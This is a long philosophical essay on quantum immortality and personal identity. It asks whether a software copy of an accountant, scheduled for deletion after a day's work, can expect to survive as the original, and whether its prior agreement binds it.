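Ćirković thinks that whether one should expect to survive in some branch depends on one's theory of personal identity. If the observer continues in every branch, the chance that he survives in at least one is 100 per cent. If he continues in none, it is zero, and if he is only the person in the surviving branch, it is 50 per cent. Believers in quantum immortality need the first answer. But that answer would still be 100 per cent if the surviving branch had a weight of one in a billion, so someone can be certain that a survivor will exist and still think it matters how much weight the survivors have.

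Mallah uses his measure of consciousness to object to Tappenden. Renormalising would be right if the total amount of a person's consciousness stayed constant, so that the surviving branch gained whatever the fatal one lost. Mallah sees no way for this to happen, because he assumes that a mind depends on what its physical parts are doing, and a death in one branch doesn't change what anything is doing in another. The surviving branch therefore has a measure of 0.5, just as it would if nobody had died, and the total falls from 1 to 0.5. The survivors' share of what is left is 0.5/0.5, or 100 per cent, and Mallah thinks people mistake this share for the total amount.

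Mallah imagines that the fatal outcome takes several minutes to kill. During that time, some of the observer's successors are unharmed and others are dying, and taking part was obviously a bad idea. The survivors are no better off once the others have died, because consciousness doesn't jump from the dead into the living. If the deaths are instantaneous instead, the survivors end up in exactly the same physical state, so he concludes that the final situation is no better.

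Someone who accepts Tegmark's conditions could reply that the slow case includes several minutes of fear, which the second condition excludes. But we can remove the fear without making the death instantaneous. Suppose the successor in the fatal branch lives for a tenth of a second, or even a hundredth, and notices nothing. She still exists, with half the weight and a whole life ahead of her to lose. If that loss counts, it would be strange if cutting out the last hundredth of a second made it vanish. It is also unclear whether any death could be quick enough to avoid the problem. Ćirković, who supports Tappenden, remarks that one can always find a small interval between a measurement and its effects.

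### What our ages tell us

Mallah's other main argument is that if people were immortal in the sense believers intend, they should expect to find themselves extremely old. Suppose a person lives for 80 ordinary years and then survives for another 8,000, with no loss of measure. Only about 1 per cent of her experience falls within a normal lifespan. If the extra years go on for ever, the fraction is zero. Yet everyone who considers the argument is an ordinary age, which would be very unlikely if most of a person's experience came later. Tegmark agreed that if the argument for immortality had no flaw, he should expect to be the oldest person on the planet.

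Mallah doesn't deny that someone might survive in some branch at any age, but the measure of those branches decreases over time. If it halved every year after age 80, all the later years would add up to less than two years at full measure, even though they never ended. He doesn't think this is immortality in any meaningful sense.

One objection is that an immortal also has an ordinary youth, during which Mallah's reasoning would lead her to the wrong conclusion. Mallah replies that the reasoning still gives the right answer for almost all observations. This reply works only if people should treat their present moment as if it were drawn at random from all the moments of their lives, which is debatable. Someone who starts a book at the beginning and reaches page 3 has no evidence that the book is short, because long books have a page 3 too. The argument from ages therefore adds some support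 to the case against immortality, but it relies on an assumption about random sampling that the slow-death case doesn't need. It also doesn't apply to someone who claims only that a person should expect to survive one sudden quantum event.

### Wallace and Carroll

In *The Emergent Multiverse* (2012), Wallace calls the belief in quantum immortality "sensationalism" and its rejection "deflationism". He endorses Papineau's reply and adds that if people should expect to survive just because nobody experiences oblivion, they should expect to survive in a single world too. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* answers that a single world might contain no survivor, whereas many worlds always will. That difference is real, but C1, the truism that nobody finds themselves dead, is true in a single world too, so it can't support C2 by itself. The support has to come from the existence of a successor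 in another branch, so we still have to ask whether the successor's weight matters.

Wallace also holds that anyone who prefers certain life to certain death must prefer to live in heavy branches and die in light ones. Someone who counts only survivors does not have this preference. In the table, they value the box at 0 whether the fatal branch has a weight of 0.05 or 0.999. If its weight reaches 1, no one survives, and the value presumably drops to −100. Saunders objected to naive branch counting for a similar reason, that it ignores a branch's weight unless the weight is exactly zero.

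Even so, Wallace admits that he has no conclusive refutation. He thinks some room for doubt remains because philosophers disagree so much about death.

Carroll relies more on how people feel. In *Something Deeply Hidden*, he observes that the prospect of sudden oblivion upsets many of us, apart from any grief it would cause others. All the branches that come from the present one are equally real, so the branch with oblivion is as much a part of a person's future as the branch with survival. Someone who dreads oblivion therefore has a reason to avoid the experiment, even though a successor in another branch will survive and say that all went well.

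### O'Brien on the costs of saying no

In *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* (2025, accepted by *Synthese*), Mark O'Brien argues that rejecting the idea that people should expect to survive has drawbacks for many-worlds theorists who, like Carroll and Wallace, want to believe in the quantum state and as little else as possible. He doesn't claim to prove the idea. To avoid the problem of delay, he considers only ideal cases in which death coincides with the branching.

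O'Brien separates the question of whether a survivor has gained evidence for the many-worlds interpretation, as Tegmark claimed, from the question of whether someone should expect beforehand to survive. The answer could be yes to the first and no to the second.

O'Brien discusses Papineau's *David Lewis and Schrödinger's Cat* (2004), which argues that having survived is not evidence for the many-worlds interpretation. Papineau's reason is that the interpretation guarantees there will be a survivor but doesn't make it likelier that the survivor will be me. O'Brien replies that if a person is just a series of connected stages, the survivor learns nothing from "I am the survivor", because there is nobody else left whom "I" could refer to. Someone who sees spin-up does learn something, because another successor saw spin-down. He thinks Papineau's claim makes sense only if each person has an essential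 identity, beyond physical and psychological facts, that settles in advance which outcome will be theirs.

O'Brien sees a second drawback to accepting Papineau's argument. The constants of physics seem to lie within the narrow range that allows life, and some philosophers explain this by supposing that there are many universes with different constants. Observers can exist only in the suitable ones, so it is no surprise that they find themselves there. The philosopher Roger White objected that other universes don't make it any more likely that this universe would allow life. O'Brien thinks Papineau's argument has the same structure as White's, so anyone who accepts it should give up the many-universe explanation. Carroll, Wallace and Papineau have all shown some sympathy for that explanation.

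Mallah's account suggests that many-worlds theorists can avoid both problems. Suppose 200 people out of 10 billion take part in the thought experiment and about 100 survive. Whether there is one world or many, about 100 in 10 billion people will then find that they are survivors. Being a survivor is therefore no evidence for or against many worlds, and this result does not depend on anyone having an essential identity. The constants of physics differ because, if there were only one universe and its constants were wrong for life, nobody would exist to notice. Mallah can therefore accept the many-universe explanation of the constants and still deny that survivors gain evidence for many worlds. He makes an exception for someone who is the only observer ever to exist and who survives many times. On his account, O'Brien's parallel between survival and the constants of physics holds only in a case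 like that, and even then Mallah thinks the survivor would be wrong to treat another attempt as safe.

An identity settled in advance also probably doesn't have to be a mysterious essence. On David Lewis's account, two people share a body before they divide. O'Brien thinks that only this account could help Papineau, and he takes it to involve such essences. But Short and Long are different people because they have different later stages, like the two roads in Lewis's comparison.

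O'Brien's case on the prospective question is stronger. He points out that Papineau's appeal to objective probabilities begs the question. Every outcome happens in a many-worlds universe, and the dispute is about how weights should guide expectations. He also amends premise I to cover only the value people get from their own experiences, so they can still care about their gardens and families in branches where they are dead.

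He argues that "What should I expect?" can mean either "What will happen?" or "In which futures should I expect to find myself?" The answer to the first follows the Born rule, which gives death its full weight. Only futures with a successor are relevant to the second. He compares it to asking what sort of home a child would have if one decided to have a child, where futures without a child are irrelevant.

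The comparison reveals a gap in the argument. Knowing what sort of home a child would have doesn't tell people how likely they are to have a child, or whether to try. Similarly, the answer to "If I survive, what will I find?" doesn't tell a person whether to take the risk. People ask such questions in a single world too. A patient might want to know how soon she will walk if an operation succeeds, but she would be foolish to choose between two surgeons on that basis alone.

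O'Brien could reply that someone might choose to care only about the futures in which she exists. He argues that Deutsch and Wallace's proof can't rule this out, because it starts from a set of outcomes that people already care about. A many-worlds theorist would need either an essential identity or an objective fact about what people ought to value to call such a person irrational, and theorists who want a simple picture of the world would rather avoid both.

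He is probably right that no proof can force her to change her mind. Greaves said the same about people who ignore branch weight altogether. But those people give nobody else a reason to ignore it, and she gives nobody else a reason to share her view. Anyone who wants to go on living can reject quantum immortality because it doesn't describe what they care about, without believing in essences or objective values.

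O'Brien recognises this possibility and answers it with a story about vacuum decay, in which a bubble of lower-energy empty space would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path before anyone could see it coming. In the story, people use a cheap, clean form of fusion power for more than twenty years. Physicists then complete their theory of nature and discover that the reactors should have destroyed everyone long ago, and that everyone should expect to be destroyed within the next five minutes. They eventually agree that the many-worlds interpretation is true and that people are alive only because they are in the rare branches that survived.

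At first, those who reject quantum immortality are terrified. But they can't remain terrified for decades, and shutting down the reactors at once would cause famine and war. Some become resigned, others change their minds, and children grow up thinking there is nothing to fear. O'Brien concludes that belief in quantum immortality is easier to live with, and that this is a reason to prefer it if there is no objective answer.

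This is the weakest part of his argument. If the average wait for destruction were five minutes, branches that had lasted twenty years would have a weight of about 1 in 10^900,000. The story follows only those branches, so its characters are bound to be unharmed, and they would be just as calm whether or not they were right to be. Bruce offers a useful comparison with the larvae of the sturgeon, a fish that lays hundreds of thousands of eggs. Each larva could reflect that, going back millions of years, none of its ancestors was eaten before it could breed, yet most of the larvae die within hours.

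O'Brien considers the objections that his characters are freak observers and that people tend to underestimate familiar dangers. He answers that their calm may reveal what they value. But people also grow used to living beside a volcano, and this doesn't show that they care only about futures without an eruption.

### What a human observer should expect

Some of the people most closely associated with the argument have doubted it. In his later book *Our Mathematical Universe*, Tegmark no longer thinks the observer should expect to survive with certainty, because the survivors have much less measure than the person who began the experiment. Deutsch has said the argument needs the extra assumption that people should ignore histories from which they are absent, which he guesses is false. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vaidman says he should refuse to take part in the experiment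 even for a fortune, because the worlds in which he was dead would have a much larger measure than the world in which he was rich.

So C2 doesn't follow from the fact that only survivors learn the result, even for a person who has a successor in another branch. Someone who accepts the many-worlds interpretation and wants to go on living has as much reason to avoid a danger as someone who believes in a single world. The argument can now appeal only to someone whose sole concern is that somebody survives, however little weight they have. That concern is a preference, and the quantum state gives nobody a reason to adopt it.

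Lev Vaidman describes one situation in which such a preference would matter. Suppose he must take a deadly gamble but can choose between a quantum version and a classical one with the same odds. If he most wants at least one Lev to exist in the future, he should choose the quantum version, which guarantees it. If he is terribly afraid of dying, he should choose the classical version, which offers a chance that no Lev dies.

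## Apply the survival claim to a copy deleted after a day

The copy may still believe in quantum immortality despite these objections. But even if anyone with a successor in some branch should expect to survive, that is not enough for Argument C, which concludes that the copy will go on as the original.

### Ten hours' notice

Bruce describes a situation similar to the accountant's. A scientist copied you this morning, is running tests on the copy today and will painlessly end its life this evening, while the copy protests that it is the real you. Bruce asks whether you would change places with it. In another version, the scientist will make the copy tonight while you sleep, and it will wake up in a laboratory cage instead of your bed. Bruce asks whether you would be scared to open your eyes tomorrow, and he expects most people to find this version alarming. The sleeper has a reason to be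 alarmed, since one of her successors will wake up in the cage. The accountant's copy is in the position of someone who has already woken up there and knows it.

Scheduled deletion meets only one of Tegmark's three conditions, that death be virtually certain. The deletion is triggered by an ordinary clock rather than a quantum event, so no measurement at 6 p.m. splits the copy's future into a half where it lives and a half where it doesn't. In practically every branch where the copy is working at 5:59, the employer's software deletes it a minute later.

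The copy also knows more than Tegmark's argument allows. It can know the schedule, since Tegmark's observer knows what experiment she is taking part in, but she never knows while she is alive that she is in a fatal branch. Tegmark wanted death to follow the quantum event in much less time than human perception takes, which he put at about a hundredth of a second. If the copying at 8 a.m. stands in for the quantum event, the copy knows which side of the division it is on from the start and for the 36,000 seconds it lives.

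The delay matters because Tegmark argued that the observer would be certain to survive on the grounds that exactly one observer has perceptions both before and after the event. On the accountant's morning, two minds remember 7:59 and have later perceptions. The employer could recreate Tegmark's situation by deleting the copy before it perceived anything, within a thousandth of a second (or a millionth, if it ran at a thousand times human speed). The mind at 7:59 could then expect to carry on as the original. The copy hopes for that result, but it applies to the mind at 7:59, and only if the copy is deleted before it can open the tax return. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, O'Brien's recent defence of quantum immortality, doesn't help the copy either, because it covers only deaths that coincide with the branching.

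### What a believer should expect at 6:01

The copy could borrow a reply from Mallah, who thought that someone who counts only survivors can't stop at quick deaths with quantum triggers. All such a person needs is a surviving successor in some branch, however light. There probably is one, because computers sometimes fail. A disk might ignore the command to erase the file, or the employer might have a change of heart at the last moment. Suppose that such branches have a total weight of one in a billion:

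| At 6:01 p.m. | Branch weight | Original | Copy | Weight after dropping branches without the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deletion has worked | 0.999999999 | Alive | Gone | Dropped |
| The deletion has failed | 0.000000001 | Alive | Still at its desk | 1 |

If the copy drops the branches where it is dead and renormalises, it should be certain that the deletion will fail. It should expect to be sitting at the same desk at 6:01, with the tax return finished and the whole day in its memory. If it then walks to the original's office, it should expect to find the original there.

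If the original also counts as the copy's future, the copy has a future in both rows of the table, so there are no branches to drop and nothing to rescale. Its survival would follow from the copying alone, even in a single world. If the original is only a sibling, the copy's one remaining future is the one where the deletion fails. Quantum immortality therefore adds no support to argument C on either assumption.

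The survival claim also gives the copy no reason to be indifferent to deletion. If a quantum device chose between keeping and deleting the copy with equal weights, nearly all its surviving successors would be unharmed. When an ordinary clock starts the deletion, the copy survives mainly in branches where something has gone wrong, so a believer has to ask which faults are most common. If nine-tenths of the surviving weight belongs to branches where the software erased part of the file before it stopped, the copy should be 90 per cent confident of carrying on with a damaged mind.

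Even a small chance of a secret backup could change what the copy should expect. Alexey Turchin's paper *Forever and Again* compares two ways of being alive in 2100. Turchin gives cryonics, the freezing of people in the hope of reviving them later, a 0.1 per cent chance of success, and natural survival a chance of one in a million. Cryonics is a thousand times more likely, so someone who is sure to survive in some branch should expect to survive that way, and Turchin concludes that such a person should sign up. The copy could reason similarly about a technician who might have kept a secret backup. If that happened in branches with a weight of one in a million, the copy should be about 99.9 per cent confident of waking from the backup. A copy that took quantum immortality seriously would therefore worry about half-erased files and hope that someone had kept an unauthorised backup.

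### Losing the day instead of the mind

One argument does lead to the original, but it relies on forgetting rather than branching. Turchin explores the view that a person is a pattern of information, so any exact copy of a person is that person. He compares the idea to Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library, which in Turchin's telling holds endless copies of every possible book. If one copy disappears, the book is still in the library, and so are versions of it with a few misprints.

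On this view, what a person experiences next depends only on the current state of their mind. In another essay, *Magic by forgetting*, Turchin imagines someone with a rare disease who empties his mind so thoroughly that he forgets he is ill. For a moment, his mind is identical to those of his counterparts in other worlds whose minds are also blank, and the healthy ones among them outnumber the ill by a thousand to one. If his next experience is picked at random from all those that follow that state, his chance of still having the disease is about one in a thousand.

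In *Forever and Again*, Turchin applies the same reasoning to fatal accidents. Suppose a woman goes out on Monday and a car kills her. In other worlds she stayed at home, and soon afterwards she no longer remembers whether she went out that day. Most of the people who then have her memories never encountered the car. Turchin concludes that she is more likely to survive as someone who stayed in than as someone who went out and miraculously escaped.

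If we replace the car with deletion, this becomes an argument for the copy. Without their last ten hours, the copy and the original would both have the memories of the mind that existed at 8 a.m. A copy that lost its day could therefore claim to be the same mind as the original.

This argument requires what Turchin calls state-based identity, the view that two minds are the same if they are in the same state. The alternative is path-based identity, the view that a person continues only along a chain of causes, as Greaves's successors do. Miller and Turchin's *Quantum Immortality* describes survival through many-worlds branching as path-based. It contrasts this with survival through chance duplicates in an enormous universe, which is state-based and doesn't need quantum mechanics. So a copy that relies on forgetting has switched to state-based identity and can no longer appeal to the physics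 of branching.

Even if state-based identity is true, deletion doesn't make the copy forget anything. At 5:59 it remembers the whole day. At 6 p.m. the employer's software stops the program and erases the file. This never produces a running mind that has the copy's memories up to 8 a.m. but not the later ones. A commenter on *Magic by forgetting* raised this objection using the example of a mind running in a damaged robot body. The mind starts a script that deletes it, leaves the computer idling for a while and then boots a new mind that knows nothing about the world. The commenter concluded that the first mind dies. Its idling computer may be in the same state as countless others, but that doesn't move the mind into any of them.

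Turchin replied that the trick needs a hundred robots of the same type that all routinely go blank, with only one of them damaged. The commenter answered that if the robots are truly blank, none of them is you. Turchin then said that he could forget one particular thing and keep most of what makes him himself. That is true, but it describes a mind that keeps running without one memory, and the deleted copy stops running.

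The employer could try to bridge the gap by erasing the copy's memories one at a time, latest first, while it was awake. The copy would then pass through a state like the one it was in at 8 a.m., but it would also pass through states like last Tuesday's and last year's, and end up with hardly any memories. Nothing about the 8 a.m. state makes it the point where the copy should leave this sequence and carry on as someone else.

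A copy that forgets its last ten hours doesn't match the original at 6 p.m., because the original has had a day of its own by then. The copy matches the mind at 8 a.m., and two minds followed from that state, one of which did the tax return. Turchin allows a person's next moment to lie in the past. If he is right, and if the two continuations are equally likely, the copy has an even chance of starting the same working day again. With nine copies, the chance would be 90 per cent. The copy would match the original at 6 p.m. only if the original also forgot its day or had spent it switched off.

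A universe large enough for chance duplicates would also contain minds exactly like the copy at 5:59, including its memory of the tax return, that nobody was about to delete. They would match the copy better than the original does, because the copy wouldn't need to forget anything to be in the same state as them. So on state-based identity, too, the copy should expect to find itself undeleted more than it expects to wake as the original.

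### Whether forgetting gives a mind more measure

Turchin also uses forgetting to answer people like Mallah, who reject quantum immortality because the survivors have less measure than the person who faced the danger. In Turchin's example, two women called Alice live in different parts of a vast universe, and their memories are identical except that one had a green cup as a child and the other a yellow one. In old age both forget the colour. Turchin says that they are now the same person, with twice the measure that either Alice had before. If one of them then dies, the measure only falls back to what each Alice had before forgetting.

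By this reckoning, forgetting one bit of information (the answer to one yes-or-no question) doubles a mind's measure. Forgetting 1,000 bits would multiply the measure by 2^1000, or about 10^301, and make up for a thousand rounds of an experiment, each with a 50 per cent chance of death. Turchin adds that this seems to work only for duplicates with no causal connection, and that it isn't clear whether quantum branches can merge in this way.

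The doubling depends on how common each answer is. If 99 out of every 100 Alices had a green cup, forgetting the colour would multiply a green-cup Alice's measure by only 100/99, but a yellow-cup Alice's by 100. All the other Alices have to forget too, since an Alice who remembers the colour of her cup doesn't match one who has forgotten it.

Turchin recognises that, under this rule, people could destroy their own memories and count themselves better off with each one lost, which he calls obviously absurd. But he blames the absurdity on the practice of multiplying a person's prospects by their measure. If damaging your own brain counts as a gain under that practice, he thinks, the practice can't be used to dismiss quantum immortality.

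Forgetting doesn't increase the total measure in Mallah's formula, though, because the formula adds up the weight of every distinct observer. Two Alices with a weight of 1 each have a total measure of 2 both before and after they forget the cup. If one dies, the total falls to 1. Forgetting only increases the number of people who fit the description "has exactly these memories".

The same count applies to the accountant. Suppose the original and the copy both forget their day at 5:59, and the employer then deletes the copy. By Turchin's count, the copy's measure goes from 1 to 2 and back to 1, so it has lost nothing. By Mallah's, two minds have become one, and the survivor has also lost a day's memories.

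Another commenter on *Magic by forgetting* argued that mixing people up can't reduce the number who are ill. Turchin worked through an example with three copies, one of which has a disease. If all three forget which they are, the ill copy has a 2/3 chance of being cured and each healthy copy has a 1/3 chance of falling ill, so the expected numbers of cures and new illnesses are both 2/3. Turchin accepted the argument but asked whether the procedure would still benefit someone who knew he was ill and didn't care about the others. The commenter agreed that it would, but replied that equally selfish healthy copies would refuse to take part, so it could work only by putting at risk those who forget for some other reason, such as falling asleep.

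In the accountant's case, the exchange would be between two minds, the original and the copy. If both forget which they are, the copy's confidence that it faces deletion falls from 100 per cent to 50, while the original's rises from zero to 50. The employer still deletes the mind on the copy's computer. Forgetting only puts both back in the position of minds waiting for a screen to show "original" or "copy".

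Software copies could be merged, which raises a puzzle with no generally accepted solution. In *The Anthropic Trilemma*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) imagines a mind on a computer that buys a quantum lottery ticket with a one-in-a-billion chance of winning. If it wins, the computer makes a trillion copies of it, lets them enjoy the news for ten seconds and merges them back into one. If every copy adds to the amount of experience, there is about a thousand times as much experience of winning as of losing during those ten seconds (10^12 × 10^-9 = 1,000), so the mind should be almost certain of seeing itself win. Because the merging feels like nothing, it should apparently also expect to remain a winner.

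Yudkowsky was reluctant to accept any of the solutions. One is to agree that a program can influence its own future by copying and merging itself. Another, which Bostrom suggested to him, is that the program should expect to have won after five seconds but to have lost after fifteen, even though no winner later becomes a loser. A more drastic answer is that nobody has a personal future to anticipate. Denying that extra copies add experience may not help, because each copy could look at a slightly different scene and forget it just before the merger. Quantum branches avoid the puzzle because splitting and merging them leaves their total measure unchanged, but Yudkowsky didn't see how to find a similar rule for programs.

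If nobody has a personal future, the copy can't look forward to the original's evening any more than to its own. The other answers concern minds that somebody merges, and the employer doesn't merge any. Yudkowsky's method wouldn't even work on the accountant at 6 p.m. It compares two programs bit by bit, keeping the bits that match but deleting everything if any differ. After ten hours apart, the copy and the original would differ in many bits, so the method would destroy both.

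### Parfit's sleeping pill

People sometimes lose their latest memories and carry on. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit mentions sleeping pills that he had taken. They can leave someone awake for an hour but unable to remember the second half of that hour the next morning. During that half-hour, the person remembers his past as usual, but he will never remember what he is doing, thinking or feeling. Parfit calls this being on a psychological branch-line, which ends when the person falls asleep.

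The name comes from his Branch-Line Case. A scanner on Earth records the state of a man's body and brain, and a machine on Mars uses the recording to build a replica. The man survives the scan but learns that his heart will fail within a few days. The replica, who has all his memories up to the scan, will live for another forty years. For those few days the two lives overlap, and the men can talk to each other.

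The copy's afternoon resembles both cases. In each, a line of memory is about to end, and someone will carry on with all the memories from before it began. If we looked only at which memories survive, we might think the copy was in much the same position as someone who had taken the pill.

But the same body and brain wake up after the pill. Suppose the man who took it bangs his head during the lost half-hour. He will wake up with a bruise and no memory of how he got it. His brain also carries his character and older memories through that half-hour, so any damage to them would still affect him in the morning. He has a successor who is missing some memories. By contrast, if a fault scrambled half the copy's mind at 5 p.m., the original wouldn't notice. Parfit makes the same point about the Branch-Line Case, in which the replica feels nothing when the man pinches himself or when the man's heart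 fails.

The distinction is harder to draw for software. Suppose the original spends the day switched off. At 6 p.m. the employer could remove every change made to the copy's file since 8 a.m. and restart it. That would be like the pill, because the edited mind comes from the copy. Or the employer could delete the copy and start the original. If the editing was perfect, the two procedures would produce identical files, and it is hard to see why anyone should care much which one the employer used. This is the best case for state-based identity. But it supports the claim that the copy survives only if the original was switched off all day, and the accountant's original was busy with other things.

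Parfit didn't think keeping the same brain was what mattered, and he was much less troubled by the Branch-Line Case than most people would be. He denies that the man's prospect is "almost as bad as ordinary death", though he grants that it is natural to think so if the replica is someone else. In a later reply, Parfit (1987) has the replica tell him not to be concerned, because it will look after his children and write the book he has planned. He says a reductionist should regard this prospect as "about as good as ordinary survival". If he is right, the copy has even less to regret, since its life has overlapped with the original's for only ten hours instead of a few days.

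This strongly supports the copy's calm, but it doesn't support argument C. Parfit says that the man on the branch-line will die on Earth and can't hope to wake up on Mars with forty years ahead of him. Parfit thinks the man should mind this less than an ordinary death, because the replica will continue nearly everything he cares about, but he doesn't say that the man should expect to have the replica's experiences. A copy that agrees with Parfit can be content for the original to finish its book, but it still can't expect to experience the original's evening.

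The philosopher Cian Dorr (2006) asked students whether, on the branch-line, they would feel much as if they were about to die without a replica or much as if they were about to lose a few days' memories. The copy has already chosen the second answer by comparing its deletion to an evening lost to a sedative. But someone who loses an evening wakes up with a gap in their memory, while the original has none because it was awake for the same ten hours and remembers what it did.

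## Decide whether agreement before copying binds the copy afterwards

The copy has one more defence that doesn't require it to expect the original's evening. Before 8 a.m. the accountant knew that one successor would do the tax return and face deletion. It considered how the day would go for both successors and agreed, and the copy remembers agreeing. If the decision was sensible and everything has gone to plan, the copy seems to have no grounds for changing its mind at 6 p.m.

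Greaves quotes a principle from Wallace that seems to support the view that an agreement made before copying binds the copy. If someone has rationally chosen a strategy for a later time and has since learnt nothing relevant to it, they should keep to it when the time comes. In the quantum debate, the principle lets Alice, before her measurement, adopt the bets her successors would make while still unsure which Alice they are. Greaves finds the principle reasonable.

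It requires that the accountant's choice at 7:59 was rational and that the copy has learnt nothing relevant since. Suppose the choice was rational. The copy now knows the truth of the thought "I am the copy and not the original", which no one could truthfully have thought at 7:59.

### Whether "I am the copy" is relevant news

One answer is that the copy learns nothing new by finding out that it is the copy, because the accountant already had the whole schedule. In *Probability in the Everett World*, a set of comments on Wallace and Greaves, Price describes an agent who reasons this way about a quantum coin-tosser. The agent sees heads, infers that tails has come up in another branch, and concludes that the world is exactly as he predicted, so he learns nothing about the weights from the result. Price suspects that a many-worlds believer ought to reason like this, which would be a problem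 for anyone hoping to test the theory. The copy could reason the same way about its own position, since it always knew that there would be a copy thinking these thoughts.

One could also argue that the plan already covered this case: "If I find that I am the copy, I will go quietly." Similarly, a gambler who agreed to pay if a coin landed tails can't refuse by saying that the result is new information.

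The opposite answer starts from the ten minds that should each refuse a £2 bet on being the original while their screens are blank. A mind whose screen then showed "original" should take the bet, if it still could. The same ten minds exist as before, and this one has only learnt which of them it is, but that is enough to change what it should do.

Such news would be irrelevant only to an agent who cared about the arrangement as a whole and not about its own place in it. Price's objection to one of Wallace's arguments for the Born rule shows how strange that agent would be. The argument assumes that a rational agent is indifferent between two bets that lead to the same overall quantum state. Price replies that if preferences depended only on the overall state, the winner and loser of any bet should be equally content afterwards, because both belong to the same state. He calls this a "Buddhist"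 sort of contentment, and says it would leave decision theory with nothing to work on. A copy with this attitude could stand by the plan, but only because it would have been no happier to learn that it was the original than that it was the copy.

The gambler is a better model for the copy only if the accountant took a gamble. On Saunders's view it did, and the copy has since learnt that it lost. On Greaves's view, the accountant was certain to become each successor, so it took no gamble. It agreed because the gains in one of its futures would outweigh what happened in the other. By 6 p.m. the original's gains are no longer in the copy's future, so the copy no longer has that reason to agree.

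Even on Saunders's view, someone can keep to a plan and still mind how it turned out. The gambler may pay up and think he was right to bet, but he has still lost money. The principle is about which strategy to follow, not how to feel about the result, so at most it would show that the copy shouldn't lock the office door at five to six.

### What diachronic consistency requires

*A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions* (Wallace 2009) uses an axiom called diachronic consistency, which means consistency across time. Suppose an agent's action leaves it with successors in several branches, each of whom will then have a choice to make. If every successor will prefer one option to another, the agent must now prefer the plan in which each takes the option they prefer. The formal version in *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*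 (Mandolesi 2018) also covers indifferent successors. If at least one successor has a preference and the others either agree or are indifferent, the agent must share that preference.

This axiom requires the earlier agent's plans to follow its successors' preferences, so it doesn't oblige the copy to respect the morning's decision. Suppose the employer has a spare computer, so the original would lose nothing if the copy kept running. If the original is indifferent and the copy would rather go on living, the axiom implies that the accountant should have preferred, at 7:59, a plan that let the copy live, which counts against the agreement.

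If the original would have to share its salary or its flat with the copy, it might prefer that the copy be deleted. The two successors would then disagree about a single decision, and the axiom doesn't settle the disagreement. This problem doesn't arise for Wallace, because successors in different branches can't affect each other, and each chooses only for its own branch.

Wallace defends the axiom by arguing that nobody could act without it, because carrying out a plan takes time and a person whose preferences kept changing would never finish anything. He allows for local exceptions, such as asking a friend not to let you order a third glass of wine. People regard that as a conflict between you now and you later and don't usually call it rational.

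He then considers a case very close to the accountant's, in which someone makes a copy of himself, sends it to do a dangerous or disagreeable task, and takes steps to stop it shirking. Wallace calls this "arguably callous" but not irrational. A person can treat an occasional copy as someone else with different interests and still manage the rest of his life. But quantum branching happens trillions of times a second, and someone who was at odds with his successors after every branching couldn't plan anything.

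So Wallace's defence of the axiom doesn't extend to a mind that someone copies once. It might extend to the minds in Hanson's forecast, where short-lived copies do most of the work. If most of them rebelled in the late afternoon, nobody could plan a working day around them. An employer would therefore have a good reason to want copies that kept to the plan, but that wouldn't show that the copies would lose nothing by keeping to it.

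### An axiom that ignores the original

Mandolesi finds a second assumption in the axiom, which he calls Branch Independence. He illustrates it with bets on an electron's spin, where up and down have equal weights:

- Bet A pays $1,000 on up and costs $100 on down.
- Bet B pays $1,000 on up and costs nothing on down.
- Bet C starts with bet B, and anyone who sees down then plays bet A.

The axiom requires anyone who would rather play A than do nothing to prefer C to B. Caring by weight also favors C. Under C, branches with a total weight of 0.75 receive $1,000 and branches with a weight of 0.25 pay $100, so C is worth $725 on average, compared with $500 for B. But Mandolesi imagines a person who doesn't yet accept the Born rule. After seeing down in bet B, this person might reflect that he already has successors with $1,000 in other branches, and that adding more is not worth making someone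 pay $100. Mandolesi sees nothing unreasonable in this. The axiom rules out this reasoning because it doesn't let a decision in one branch depend on what exists in the others.

If there is a spare computer, the original will have the same evening whether or not the employer deletes the copy. Under Branch Independence, the copy should ignore anything that is the same either way and compare only its deletion with its continued life. But its whole case for accepting deletion is that the original lives on, so it can't also rely on the axiom. Someone with the desire that David Lewis thought counted, "let at least one of us survive", would also violate the axiom as Mandolesi reads it, because how much they wanted the copy to survive would depend on whether the original did.

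*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* raises a further difficulty. The axiom seems to imply that the people in O'Brien's fusion story are wrong to lose their fear of destruction. But O'Brien points out that most of their successors are dead and have no preferences, so it is unclear how to apply the axiom at all.

In the accountant's case, there are two successors to consult at 5:59 p.m., one of whom may object, but by 6:01 only the original is left, and the original is content. If only living successors count, the employer can make a disputed plan unanimous by deleting whoever objects. Any test of whether the successors approve therefore has to include asking the copy while it still exists.

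### The signature on the form

In *Decisions, Decisions*, Price (2008) imagines that a shark has bitten off his right leg and a hospital offers to grow him a new one by making a mirror-image copy of his left. The risks are small, so it seems sensible to agree. He then learns that the surgeons will make a mirror-image copy of his whole body, remove the copy's right leg and attach it to him. The copy will wake up in another ward with no legs. When the copy complains, someone will hand him the consent form on which "he" accepted the risk of ending up like this.

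Price is much less happy about the operation once he knows this. It doesn't help to be told that he is certain to be the one with two legs, or that the other ward is in a quantum branch of very low weight.

The legless man can't say that somebody else signed the form, because the man who signed it was his past self just as much as the other patient's. But an ordinary patient who signs such a form accepts a small chance of a bad result, whereas here someone was certain to wake up without legs. An ordinary patient can also change his mind until the surgeon begins, but the legless man can't, because he doesn't exist until the copying is under way. The accountant's copy has ten hours to object. If it says at 5 p.m. that it wants to go on living, it looks like a patient who has withdrawn his consent, and few people would let a hospital carry on because he had agreed that morning.

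The employer could reply that the accountant gave a promise, not just consent, and that promises are meant to survive a change of mind. This reply has some force, because the copy can hardly claim the accountant's memories and friendships while disowning the accountant's obligations. If another mind has been waiting all day for the computer, the copy's refusal would also hurt someone who relied on the promise. Even so, courts rarely force people to turn up for a job they have promised to do, and dying is far more to demand of someone. A promise also doesn't reduce the harm of keeping it, just as a mother who gives up her seat in a lifeboat because she promised to do so still drowns.

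### One successor's gain and another's loss

The agreement might still be fair to the copy if the original's gains made up for what the copy loses. In Carroll's bet, a person stakes a dollar at even odds to win a million. If we count each dollar as one unit of utility, the bet is worth 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1 = 499,999.50 before the branches divide, and anyone who cares about both successors should take it. After they divide, the loser gets nothing for his dollar, although taking the bet was right. Likewise, the accountant may have been right to agree even though the copy gets nothing in return.

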